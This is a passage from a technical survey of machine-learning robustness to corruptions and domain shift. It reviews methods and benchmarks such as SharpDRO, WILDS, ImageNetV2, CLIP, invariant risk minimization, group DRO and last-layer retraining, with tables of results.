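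The radius is also small compared with many ordinary changes. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and an opponent changes them all equally, a radius of 0.64 allows each to change by only 0.0017, less than half of one brightness level out of 256. Brightening the whole image by a tenth of the range is a change of length about 39, some 60 times the certified radius. The classifier may well label an image correctly after it has been brightened, rotated or shifted by a few pixels, but the certificate does not cover these changes.

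### Flat minima for the most severe corruptions

An intermediate approach focuses on the worst-affected group of images instead of the worst possible change to each image. *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2023) considers training data in which severe corruption is rare. In its experiments, about 37% of the training images were clean, another 37% had the mildest corruption, and only 0.3% had the most severe, or roughly 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

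Ordinary training has little reason to do well on so few images. Training that concentrates on the group with the highest loss gives them more weight, but a large network can fit 150 images without learning anything that applies to new ones. SharpDRO, the method in this paper, tries to prevent this by also minimizing sharpness, the largest increase in loss that a small change to the weights can cause:

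E over Q of [ ℓ(θ) + max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (ℓ(θ + ε) − ℓ(θ)) ].

Q is the worst-affected group, ε is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Suppose two settings of the weights both have a loss of 0.1 on the severe images. A small change raises the loss to 0.12 for one setting and to 0.9 for the other, so their sharpness is 0.02 and 0.8. SharpDRO steers training toward the first setting, which lies in a flat minimum. The reasoning is that new images shift the loss a little, much as a change to the weights does, so the loss should rise less at a flat minimum. The search for ε resembles adversarial training, but it changes the weights instead of the image and takes a single step. This step roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

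The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise.

| Training method | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.9% | 85.9% | 78.8% |
| Worst group only | 90.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Flat minimum for all data | 93.2% | 82.1% | 75.4% |
| SharpDRO | 92.9% | 88.4% | 84.7% |

Neither component of SharpDRO helps with severe noise by itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained to reach a flat minimum over all the data, the many clean images determine the result. At severity 5, SharpDRO beat ordinary training by about 3 to 4 points on harder datasets, a smaller advantage than on easier ones.

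Developers often do not know how badly each training image is corrupted. A second version of SharpDRO therefore gives more weight to images on which the network's confidence falls sharply when its weights change. It reached 84.3% at severity 5, almost as high as the version trained with known severities. In all these tests, the training set contained the same corruption as the test set, so the results show that a network can learn more from a few severe examples, but not that it can handle a corruption absent from its training set.

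### Denoising in multimodal models

In vision-language models, developers can add noise to the features that represent the image's patches instead of to the image. A language model processes these features along with the question, but ordinary training scores only the text of its answer, so it controls the visual features only indirectly. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) add a second training task. They mix noise into the features of some patches, mostly the visually prominent ones, and replace a few of the others with a blank. A small additional network then has to recover the clean features from the language model's middle layers. Developers remove this network after training, so it doesn't slow the finished model.

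The researchers trained two versions of LLaVA and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-VL with and without this method, keeping the training otherwise identical. On clean images, the method improved the three models' scores on 15, 18 and 17 of 18 benchmarks, respectively. The researchers also added noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruptions to the images in 11 benchmarks. At the highest severity, the detailed results for one LLaVA version and Qwen show improvements for every combination of benchmark and corruption type.

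As with relative mCE, the drop from clean to corrupted images separates greater robustness from general improvement:

| Test at the highest severity | Ordinary training | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, general reasoning (MMStar), noise | 33.7 to 29.5, a drop of 4.2 | 36.8 to 35.3, a drop of 1.5 |
| LLaVA, questions about scenes (GQA), noise | 61.9 to 57.4, a drop of 4.5 | 63.5 to 60.4, a drop of 3.1 |
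| Qwen, questions about scenes (GQA), noise | 60.2 to 47.3, a drop of 12.9 | 64.6 to 53.7, a drop of 10.9 |
| Qwen, reading text in images (TextVQA), blur | 81.8 to 33.9, a drop of 47.9 | 83.7 to 35.9, a drop of 47.8 |

On GQA with noise, Qwen's advantage is 6.4 points, but it was already 4.4 points on clean images. For reading blurred text, the method improves the model's score by about two points throughout but does not make it more robust, which is understandable if the blur has erased the letters. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions, the LLaVA model with denoising scored 37.3 with severe noise and 36.2 without noise, and the noise is unlikely to have helped.

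### What each method promises, and what carries over

The five methods make promises of different strength:

| Method | Promise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Fewer errors on average, with no assurance for any one image | Three versions of each image in training |
| Adversarial training | Resistance to known attacks within a set budget | Much longer training and lower clean accuracy |
| Randomized smoothing | A vote that provably stays the same within a radius, apart from a small chance of error in the estimate | Many runs for each prediction |
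| SharpDRO | Better accuracy on severe cases that are rare in training | About twice the training work |
| Parikh and colleagues' denoising | Higher average scores on clean and corrupted images | An additional task during training |

Training against one perturbation sometimes protects against another, but rarely in full. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training reduced the error on corrupted images only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while AugMix reduced it to 12.5%. Because adversarial training also raised the clean error so much, a user who expects fog but no attackers would be better off with AugMix. Adversarial training did make predictions steadier in sequences where an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The share of frames at which the prediction changed fell from 4.3% to 2.2%, compared with 1.6% for AugMix. These small changes resemble the ones used in adversarial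 training more than the corruptions do. None of the tests included an attacker, so they don't measure how well AugMix handles worst-case changes.

Protection against worst-case changes also applies only to changes within a set limit, and the limits used by RobustBench and the smoothing example each allow changes that the other excludes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255, as RobustBench allows, gives a change of length 1.74, well beyond the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. Conversely, a change of length 0.5 to a single colour value lies within that radius but is about 16 times what RobustBench allows for one value.

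Denoising offers some evidence that training on one kind of perturbation helps with others. Parikh and colleagues altered internal features in training and images in testing, and scores also rose under blur and weather effects. But the drops in the table show that part of that gain is general improvement.

Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning an augmentation method on one set of corruptions and testing it on another set that looks different, because ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption and a method can easily fit them by accident. The validation corruptions that come with ImageNet-C are too similar to its test corruptions for this purpose. A team that expects dirty camera lenses, for example, could leave every kind of smear and spot out of training, then test on them to see how much of the gain from augmentation remains.

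## Domain shift: new places, times and populations

Researchers can simulate a dirty lens by adding smears to test images, but they cannot simulate a hospital they have never worked with. Its patients, equipment and staff habits may all differ at once, and nobody has a complete list of the differences. Researchers therefore measure domain shift on natural data. They collect labelled examples from many sources, train a model on some sources and test it on the others.

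### New hospitals and new camera sites

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten such tests, most of which use training and test data from different places, times or groups of people. In one of them, Camelyon17, the model has to decide whether a small patch from a microscope slide of lymph node tissue contains tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, and the test hospital supplies no training data. An ordinarily trained network correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from the test hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Earlier work suggests that the main difference between hospitals is how they stain their slides.

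A second dataset, iWildCam, contains photographs from cameras triggered by animals' heat or movement. The model has to identify the species from 182 possible labels. It trains on photographs from more than 200 cameras and is tested on other cameras, where the light, angle, vegetation and mix of species differ. The score is macro F1. The F1 for leopards, for example, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's "leopard" labels that are right and the share of leopards it finds. Macro F1 averages F1 over all species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. It fell from 47.0 at the training cameras to 31.0 at the new ones.

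A model may score lower in a new domain partly because the new data is harder, whatever the effect of the shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded wheat heads are difficult to detect regardless of the training data. Suppose a detector scores 80% on fields like those in its training set and 60% in a new country, where a second detector trained on fields from both countries scores 65%. The shift then accounts for about 5 of the 20 points, and harder fields account for the rest. *WILDS* makes this fairer comparison for some of its datasets, but the comparison requires plenty of labelled data from the test domain.

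| Dataset | What changes | Measure | Score without shift | Score with shift | Both scores from the test domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | No |
| iWildCam | Camera site | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Py150 | Software project | Accuracy in completing code | 75.4% | 67.9% | No |
| GlobalWheat | Country | Detection accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
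| FMoW | Year, on satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | Yes |
| PovertyMap | Country | Correlation with surveyed wealth | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |

These drops are not typical of domain shift, because the researchers chose datasets with large drops and left out others in which a real change of domain reduced performance only slightly.

Companies face the same problem in their products. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) presents data from three services of the Russian company Yandex and scores for standard models. The table gives single models' scores on data that match the training conditions and on shifted data.

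| Task | Training conditions | Shifted conditions | Measure | Matched | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Tropical, dry and mild climates, September to April | Snowy and polar climates, May to July | Typical error | 1.60 °C | 2.60 °C |
| Type of precipitation | As above | As above | Accuracy | 66.7% | 44.5% |
| English to Russian | News and parliamentary text | Reddit posts | BLEU (overlap with a human translation) | 29.5 | 21.0 |
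| Movement of nearby vehicles | Moscow in dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including rain or snow | Average position error | 1.10 | 1.41 |

Part of the loss in the second row comes from a different mix of weather. Always predicting the most common type of precipitation would have been right 37.9% of the time on the matched data but only 30.0% on the shifted data. Averaging the predictions of ten models lowered the temperature error slightly, to 1.52 °C on matched data and 2.37 °C on shifted data, which still leaves most of the gap. As with wheat, some of the shifted translation data may be harder for any model, since slang is difficult to translate.

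### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to avoid any shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They paid online workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, and gave them nearly the same instructions. Models lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 new images. The model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

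Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is at most about one point. A more worrying possibility was that developers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images. In that case, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Across their models, accuracy followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points,

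so each point gained on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This does not rule out a form of overfitting that costs every model the same amount.

The researchers' explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. They had measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class, and they assembled three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. On the images with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. On images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower. The third set, which became ImageNetV2, matched the original's selection frequencies most closely, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower. The rule for selecting images, which most dataset builders would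 regard as a detail, therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

The matching turned out to be biased. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the selection frequencies again and corrected for the bias, which left only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop unexplained. A frequency based on some ten workers is noisy, so two sets of images with the same measured frequency can differ in quality if they come from different pools. Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear image, 60% would select an unclear one, and 8 out of 10 select a particular image. If that image comes from an original dataset in which nine tenths of the images are clear, there is only a 6% chance that it is unclear. If it comes from a new pool in which half are clear, the chance is 38%.

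Reusing old test sets may also inflate the scores of language models, with the added risk that the test questions were in their training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular mathematics test, and kept them private. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did only slightly worse. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. Unlike with ImageNet, the reused test itself seems to have inflated some scores. The result is limited to models from 2024, and each new model would need fresh private questions.

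### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the regular pattern in ImageNetV2 also appears under larger shifts. They trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. Before plotting, they applied Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function from the section on randomized smoothing, to the accuracies, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that a straight line explains.

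| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

This regularity is surprising because the bounds from learning theory allow a model's accuracy on shifted data to fall almost anywhere in a wide band. Where the fit was tight, training longer, adding data from the same source or changing settings moved models along the line but not off it. Recht and colleagues had found that even an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network landed almost exactly on the line for their repeat of that dataset.

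Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they do not claim that it is the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

After the transformation Φ⁻¹, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of a model's skill, so accuracy on one set is a linear function of accuracy on the other. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every model's accuracy falls by the same amount on the transformed scale. A shift of 0.3, for instance, lowers an accuracy of 90% to 84% and one of 70% to 59%, so the better model loses less accuracy, as on ImageNetV2.

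The derivation assumes that the same images are difficult for every model. This is plausible for blurry or unusual photographs, but the assumption fails when models rely on different features, since an image with a misleading background is hard only for a model that uses the background.

Camelyon17 may be such a case. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed does not fully explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between the two accuracies. That relation was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. A developer who picks a model by its in-distribution accuracy would therefore do well for FMoW but could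 fail completely for Camelyon17, and needs some labelled data from the new domain to tell which situation applies.

### Effective robustness and the case of CLIP

Where a line exists, researchers can use it to separate robustness from general accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is

accuracy of f on shifted data − β(in-distribution accuracy of f),

where β is the accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts. On ImageNetV2, a model with 76.2% on the original images should score 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 ≈ 64.4%. If it does, its effective robustness is zero, however good or bad 64.4% may be.

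CLIP had clearly positive effective robustness. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. It classified ImageNet images by choosing the best-fitting class name, without training on ImageNet's labels. It scored 76.2% on the original test images, the same as a ResNet-101, and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, about 6 points above the line. On sketches of the same classes, CLIP scored about 60% and the ResNet about 25%.

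One explanation is that learning from captions produces features that generalize better. Another is that the web contains plenty of sketches, so that CLIP was tested on a domain it had trained on. ImageNet is the training distribution for the ResNet but not for CLIP, which means that the same formula compares the two models with different references. (ImageNet-C raises the same doubt for web-trained models.)

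Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second explanation in two ways. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed the LAION-400M images most similar to the test images, until the closest remaining images were no more similar to them than ImageNet's own training images were, and then retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall, so close copies of the test images do not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

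This filter still left many sketches that did not closely resemble any test image. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore sorted LAION images by style and trained CLIP on natural photographs alone. This model did much worse on drawings and other renditions than one whose training data included them. The two results are compatible because CLIP needed sketches in its training data, but not near-copies of the test sketches. Much of its apparent robustness to a new domain came from training data that covered that domain, so developers should not expect the same advantage on images that are rare on the web.

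### Do these benchmarks test shortcuts?

If shortcuts were a serious problem in these datasets, some models with high in-distribution accuracy should do badly on shifted data. But the line shows that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to do better on shifted data, and some researchers took this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the benchmarks instead lack the kind of shift that would expose such shortcuts.

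In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background matches the label in 95% of training images and the shape matches it in 90%. If a model classifies by background in a random share t of images and by shape in the rest, its in-distribution accuracy is 90 + 5t percent. In a new region where the background matches in m percent of images and the shape still matches in 90%, its accuracy is 90 + (m − 90)t percent.

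| Background match in the new region | Accuracy there with shape only (t = 0) | With background only (t = 1) | Relation to in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 90% | 93% | Rises |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Flat |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | Falls |

In the first row, the shortcut is less reliable than before, but a model that uses it still does best. Such models would lie on a rising line, and a method that removed the shortcut would appear to reduce accuracy. A model can score higher by ignoring the background only when the match falls below 90%.

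Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the original and new domains should then no longer have a strong positive relation. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show that relation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ordinary training matches methods designed for new domains. That finding should be read with the benchmarks in mind, because such methods have little to gain when the shortcut does not change in a harmful way. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building future tests around events that break correlations naturally, such as a pandemic.

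In defence of the benchmarks, FMoW and iWildCam contain real changes of year and place. A developer who faces one of those changes wants the model that does best under it, whether or not shortcuts are involved, and the line helps find it. The objection applies to the further conclusion that shortcuts are harmless elsewhere. A missing line also does not prove that a benchmark tests shortcuts, since noise or a small range of models can hide a relation too.

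A rising line can also come from averaging mixed results. Suppose that a more accurate model raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on seven tenths of the shifted images but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 60% to 68%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of images on which the relation reverses. The researchers found such groups in widely used benchmarks, sometimes making up more than half of the shifted test set. Such a search can always turn up some images on which better models happen to do worse, but the researchers report that their groups also share a recognizable meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The two papers have the same first author, so the second is not independent support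 for the first.

### Tabular models and robots

Recent work has extended these comparisons to data in tables. A tabular foundation model learns from a very large number of other tables. To make a prediction, it takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and does not change its weights. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three datasets from a benchmark called TableShift:

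- Voting: who turns out to vote, with the southern United States as the new domain
- Childhood Lead: which children have high levels of lead in their blood, with a different level of household poverty as the new domain
- HELOC: who will repay a home equity loan, with a different rate of repayment in the new domain

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 on shifted data, with the largest drops on Childhood Lead and the smallest on Voting. Models that scored higher in-distribution also tended to score higher on shifted data, but there were exceptions. On HELOC, the two models that scored highest after the shift had only moderate in-distribution scores.

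The models could still be unsafe to use despite these small drops. AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it stays the same under pure label shift. In the earlier screening example, it would not have changed despite the fall in correct alarms. HELOC's in-distribution test set also has only 278 rows, which gives a standard error of about 0.03, as large as many of the differences. Two of the nine models needed too much memory to run on Voting.

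Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining on real tables does not make models more robust than pretraining on artificial ones. The paper does not support this well, because it lists TabFM among the models trained on real data but elsewhere describes TabFM's training tables as synthetic. It also reports that every model lost accuracy, but its comparison of training data includes some models that improved slightly.

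Robots show much larger losses, although the shifts in this case are constructed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It tested 17 robot policies, the models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, on eight tasks. It applied 22 kinds of change before a task began, for example to the camera, the objects or the robot's starting position, and 20 kinds during it. Some of these changes are closer to perturbations than to new domains. The table gives average success rates for five of the policies.

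| Policy | Ordinary tasks | Changes before the task | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

Across all 17 policies, the losses ranged from 25.1 to 41.8 points for changes before the task and from 16.7 to 32.5 points for changes during it. The correlation between ordinary success and success after changes before the task is about 0.9, but two weak policies account for much of it. Among the 15 policies that succeed on more than 80% of ordinary tasks, the correlation is about 0.6. Ordinary scores can therefore be used to tell poor policies from good ones, but they are a weak guide for choosing among the good ones.

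Some failures look like shortcuts. Robot policies kept making the usual grasping movement after researchers removed the target object, and they followed nearly the same path when the instruction was replaced with meaningless text. The researchers caution that these results do not establish memorization as the cause.

Combinations of changes seemed to do far more harm than single ones. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of attempts with one change and 92.5% with another. If the failures were independent, it would succeed in about 65% of attempts with both changes, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. The other four policies tested on this pair scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. A policy that always succeeded at one of the eight tasks and failed the rest would score 12.5%, so the combination may have made seven of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy.

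Training on the changes helped with some more than others. The researchers trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then tested it on other tasks with the same five types of change. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With an obstacle in the robot's path, the rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with a change in camera calibration, only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

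## Training models for domains they have not seen

The robot policy π0.5 improved because researchers knew which changes to demonstrate in training, but developers rarely know what the next hospital or country will be like. In domain generalization, they train a model on several domains and hope it does well on another from which they have no data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from domain adaptation, in which developers have unlabelled examples from the target domain.

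Training a model for an unseen domain requires an assumption about how that domain relates to the training domains. According to Piratla, the usual assumption is that all domains, such as hospitals, come from one distribution over domains, so the differences between the training hospitals indicate how the next hospital will differ. But data from five hospitals is a sample of only five domains, however many images each hospital supplies.

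### Invariant risk minimization

If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the changing percentage is a hint that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Developers usually lose this hint when they shuffle all their data together. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, try to use it. Their method, IRM, looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every training domain. It splits the network into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that uses them:

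min over Φ and w of Σ R(w∘Φ, e), provided that w minimizes R(w∘Φ, e) in every training domain e.

This is hard to solve, because each condition is an optimization problem of its own. The practical version replaces the conditions with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σ [ R(Φ, e) + λ · (slope of R(w·Φ, e) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If making the predictions more or less confident would reduce the error in some domain, the slope of that domain's error with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty rises.

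Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so the digit's shape matched the label in 75% of images in every domain. The colour matched it in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. In log-odds, as in the cow example, the best weight for shape is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in every domain. The best weight for colour is 1.39 in the first training domain and 2.20 in the second, so no single weight for colour is best in both.

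| Training method | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible with shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Compared with standard training, invariant risk minimization (IRM) lowered accuracy by 17 points in the training domains and raised it by 50 points in the test domain, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem.

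This task has only one shortcut and two training domains. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM's success depends on how many there are of each. The paper assumes unlimited data and inputs that are a linear mixture of stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and varying features, whose relation to the label changes between domains. If there are more training domains than varying features, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the stable ones. Otherwise, IRM's best solution also uses varying features and has a lower training error than that predictor.

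A small example with two features shows why. The table gives the average values for cows, and the values for camels are the same with the opposite sign. Both features have the same amount of random variation in every country.

| | Greenness of the ground | Brightness of the light | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country C | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With training data from A and B, neither greenness nor brightness is invariant, because the best weight for each differs between the two countries. Their sum behaves identically in both, so it meets IRM's condition, but in country C it predicts the wrong animal. Training photographs from C would have ruled out the sum and every other combination of the two features. Real photographs vary in far more than two ways, so ruling out every shortcut could take data from hundreds of domains, which few developers have.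 Arjovsky and colleagues nevertheless found that two domains were often enough in their experiments. They suspected that in such problems no shortcut can behave the same way in both domains.

When the features combine in a non-linear way, even the rule about the number of domains no longer holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on almost all of the training data and uses the shortcuts everywhere else. With many features, the penalty for this becomes tiny. In a new domain far enough from the training domains, the predictor acts like an ordinarily trained one, and if the shortcuts reverse there, it gets nearly everything wrong. The proof shows that this predictor scores almost as well on IRM's objective as the right one, but it does not show that training would usually produce it. Still, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no real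 improvement over ERM in this setting, since ERM already does reasonably well in domains similar to the training data. They extend the result to several later variants of IRM.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

If developers already suspect a particular shortcut, they can divide the training data into groups by label and shortcut and concentrate on the group with the highest loss. This is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO):

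min over θ of max over g of E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) from group g.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and uses these weights to update the network. This adds less than 5% to training time.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds to test the method. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water, so that bird and background matched in 95% of the training images:

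| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy but was only 60.0% accurate on its worst group. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the data, so errors on them hardly lower the average.

Group DRO did not solve the problem by itself. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and the rare group is blond men. Worst-group accuracy on it was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Both networks had fitted nearly all of their training images perfectly, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. The networks had memorized the rare groups, which SharpDRO also tries to prevent.

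Sagawa and colleagues therefore used much stronger regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. For Waterbirds, they made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times its usual size.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual penalty | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
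| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |

A network under a strong penalty cannot fit every image. ERM keeps the loss lowest by fitting the rarest birds poorly, so accuracy on the worst group falls far below its earlier level. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly, and because the network can no longer memorize the training images, good accuracy on the rare ones carries over to new images. On CelebA, combining group DRO with a strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

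Models still overfit small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler approach is to show the network every group equally often. In a separate comparison with more tuning, this reached 88.0% on the worst Waterbirds group, against 91.4% for group DRO. But it did not help on MultiNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There it scored 64.8% on the worst group, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%.

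The protection covers any new mixture of the listed groups, because the error on a mixture cannot exceed the error on its worst group. It does not cover a bird in a snowy field. Developers also have to know the shortcut in advance and record it for every training image. Just Train Twice, a method that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, avoids the need to record the shortcut for every training image. It trains a simple model first, then gives the examples this model got wrong more weight in a second round of training.

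### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) show in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network that fails on waterbirds in a forest has usually still learned what a waterbird looks like. They trained ResNet-50 networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation between bird and background, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain grey.

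| Training images in which bird and background match | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without any birds on the wrong background, yet it recognized birds on a grey background almost as well as the first network did, so its features contained the necessary information about the bird. The last layer, which adds up the features to reach a decision, gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much like the sum of log-odds in the cow example.

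The remedy, deep feature reweighting, follows directly from this:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set of new images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.
3. Keep all the layers except the last one fixed, and train the last one again on these images.

The last step amounts to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and takes minutes on a single graphics processor even for a large ImageNet network. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the method matches or beats the leading methods on benchmarks with shortcuts. The new images have to be ones the network did not train on. Retraining on the original training data worked considerably less well, presumably because the network already fits those images, the same problem that hampered group DRO.

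Pretraining may have helped the method on Waterbirds, because the networks started from ImageNet weights and may have learned about birds there. A second experiment, without pretraining, used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the upper half and a harder object in the lower half. When the upper half always matched the label in training, the networks ignored the lower half and got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still classify the lower half with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but was much less accurate if it showed a car or a truck. When the upper half matched the label in 99% of training images instead of 100%, the new last layer succeeded on cars and trucks as well. Ordinary training thus often produces the right features even when the network does not use them, but a perfect and very easy shortcut can prevent this.

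Retraining the last layer cannot add a feature that the network lacks, and someone must collect balanced images for it. Collecting them is still far less work than recording the background of every training image, as group DRO requires.

### Fine-tuning without damaging good features

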